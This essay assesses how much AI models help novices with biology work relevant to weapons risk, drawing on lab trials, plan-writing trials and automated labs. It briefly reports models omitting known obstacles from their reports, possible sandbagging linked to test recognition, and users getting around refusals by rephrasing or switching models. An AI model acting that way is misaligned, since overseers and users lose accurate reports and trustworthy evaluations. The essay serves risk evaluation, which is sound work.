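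Each agent attempted each task only once, so the result does not show how consistent they were. A company that wants partners for its research also has some incentive to show that current agents fall short. Still, these are strong recent models, and choosing what to do after an ambiguous result is close to the expert judgement that Jia and colleagues say takes years to develop. Newer models may have fixed many factual mistakes but still be unable to replace an experienced supervisor.

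Recognising a failed experiment may be easier for a model than deciding what to do about it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that tests whether agents can interpret raw data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI writes that agents need to do this "reliably" to contribute to research. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, so they could have benefited from this ability only if they described their results in words.

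The trial's counts show roughly how the two obstacles combine. Of the people who requested materials, 48% made workable choices, and 41% of those succeeded at the hands-on work, for an overall success rate of 20%. Raising the share of workable choices alone to 95% would bring the overall rate to 39%, and raising the hands-on success rate alone to 95% would bring it to 46%. Raising both to 95% would bring it to 90%. This assumes that the people who chose badly were as skilled at the hands-on work as the rest, which may overestimate their skill.

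On this task, lack of correct advice and lack of skill were obstacles of similar size, and fixing either one would have helped novices significantly without making them reliable. The sceptics are right that correct advice is not enough, but Rodriguez and colleagues are also right that the original trial made lack of skill look more important than it was. Their analysis shares an author and an organisation with the article by Jia and colleagues, so the two are not wholly independent challenges to the idea of a skill barrier.

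### Answers and plans on paper

Models help novices much more when the task is done entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons risk, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants had backgrounds outside science and engineering and alternated between answering questions with and without models. The other 47 could program and did longer coding tasks, usually one each, either always with models or always without them. People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

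The lower bound of this interval is just above the upper bound for a typical task in the Active Site trial, where the central estimate was 1.42. The participants, tasks and scoring differed too much for an exact comparison, but the two studies used models from roughly the same period. The effect was much larger on written tasks, which suggests that a good deal of a model's help does not carry over to laboratory work.

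Novices with language models did better than the experts on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time and some had experience testing language models. A few novices also found questions from two of the older sets online, although the organisers asked them not to look at the answers.

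The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge. Participants must have asked for the wrong things, failed to use the best model or overruled good answers. An assisted novice's success rate can be much lower than the model's own, though the gap may shrink as people get more practice or as models need less guidance. A developer that tests only the model can therefore overestimate how dependable its help is to beginners, while tests with beginners alone can underestimate what a more skilful user would get.

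Safeguards made little difference to most participants; 89.6% reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. Refusals make help less predictable, but a user can rephrase a request or turn to another model, and the choice of models is growing. Reflection, a company that releases its models for anyone to download, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged across several categories of harm, so about one in nine gets through even before anyone modifies the model.

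In Anthropic's uplift trials, participants write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a model, a task that falls between answering a question and making a finished product. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in the trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 as notable, and add that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only eight to ten participants. Groups that small give only a very rough estimate of uplift.

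Graders in Anthropic's trials count critical failures, errors serious enough to stop a plan from working. This count is more informative than a general quality score, because a plan that is 95% correct may be useless if the remaining 5% is essential. Developers can also compare the count across models. But the average count is easy to misread as a measure of how often plans would work.

Suppose critical failures occur at random and independently, with an average of *m* per plan. The share of plans with none is then:

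P(no critical failures) = e⁻ᵐ

If fatal errors occur independently and plans average four each, about 2% of plans have none. Halving the average to two raises that share to about 14%, so about six plans in seven still contain at least one. The average would have to fall to about 0.1 for 90% of plans to have none. Real errors probably cluster, because some people and some models make many and others make few. If half the plans had four fatal errors each and the other half had none, the average would also be two, but the share with none would be 50% instead of 14%.

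A developer should therefore publish the share of plans without critical failures as well as the average number of critical failures per plan. The share is closer to what a reliability threshold should measure, and it would show whether a model had improved bad plans slightly or produced a few complete ones. The difference matters because a model that cuts the average from eight failures to four may leave its users no more likely to succeed.

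A plan in which graders find no critical failures still falls well short of showing a dependable result. If graders catch 90% of failures and the true average is two per plan, about 18% of the plans they judge to be clean still contain at least one. The author might also be unable to produce another clean plan for a slightly different situation, and a trial in which each person writes only one plan cannot measure this.

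A novice with a clean plan can still fail to carry it out. In the Active Site trial, 29 people had a workable combination and method, which is roughly equivalent to having a clean plan for one task, and 17 of them failed. Plans also depend on assumptions about equipment and supplies that may be wrong. Someone who understands the plan can adjust it, but someone who copied it from a model may have to ask the model again, and would then need to describe accurately what went wrong.

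This last difficulty affects more than just novices. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than their predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI was describing the models' behaviour in general, not in biology. But a user who cannot check the work would not know that an obstacle existed, and a report that looked clean could hide the fault that made another attempt necessary.

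### When machines replace the novice

If an AI model can run laboratory equipment itself, the novice's lack of manual skill matters much less. Evaluators have started to test this with simulations, which are safer and cheaper than a real laboratory. Sequitur Research's exercise required GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out several weeks' worth of simulated work on three harmless organisms. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by Turner, the model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance after the run began.

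This simulation covers several of the points at which novices in the Active Site trial failed, including recovery from mistakes, which a written test can hardly measure. It also makes reliability easier to measure, because evaluators can restart the same project many times. Repeating an eight-week trial with 153 people twenty times would be impractical.

A simulation, however, contains only the difficulties its designers thought to include. Sequitur's simulation also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility with several kinds of support. A high success rate would therefore show that the model could manage a good automated laboratory in simulation, but would be little evidence that it could help a novice in a rented room. Sandbagging is also a risk. According to thezvi, OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

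Evaluators can test one part of this ability without simulating a whole laboratory. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes a task in which the model writes code to operate a laboratory robot. Using a robot depends less on the novice's manual skill, and if the code is right and the machine works, the result should be much the same on each run. The model also outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks, but those scores are weak evidence of whether a novice could carry out its instructions successfully.

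Automated laboratories already exist. *Using a GPT-5 driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a system in which GPT-5 designed experiments to make protein production cheaper, and equipment owned by the company Ginkgo ran them. People did little more than prepare, load and unload materials. The task was harmless and took place in a professional facility, but it showed that a model could direct physical experiments without relying on a beginner's technique.

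Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have gone further with AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, thinks such systems can reduce the practical skill users need, and so could make both useful and dangerous work more accessible. But he notes that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared its supplies, handled a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations also involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals.

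The person who types a request into such a system may need very little skill, because the people who built and run it supply the expertise. The main obstacle for a malicious novice would then be getting access. An operator could check its customers' identities and refuse suspicious work, as long as someone reviews requests before the machines start. A threshold based on what a non-expert can reliably do would have to specify whether that person works alone at a bench or has an account with such a laboratory, since the same model could lead to very different success rates in the two settings.
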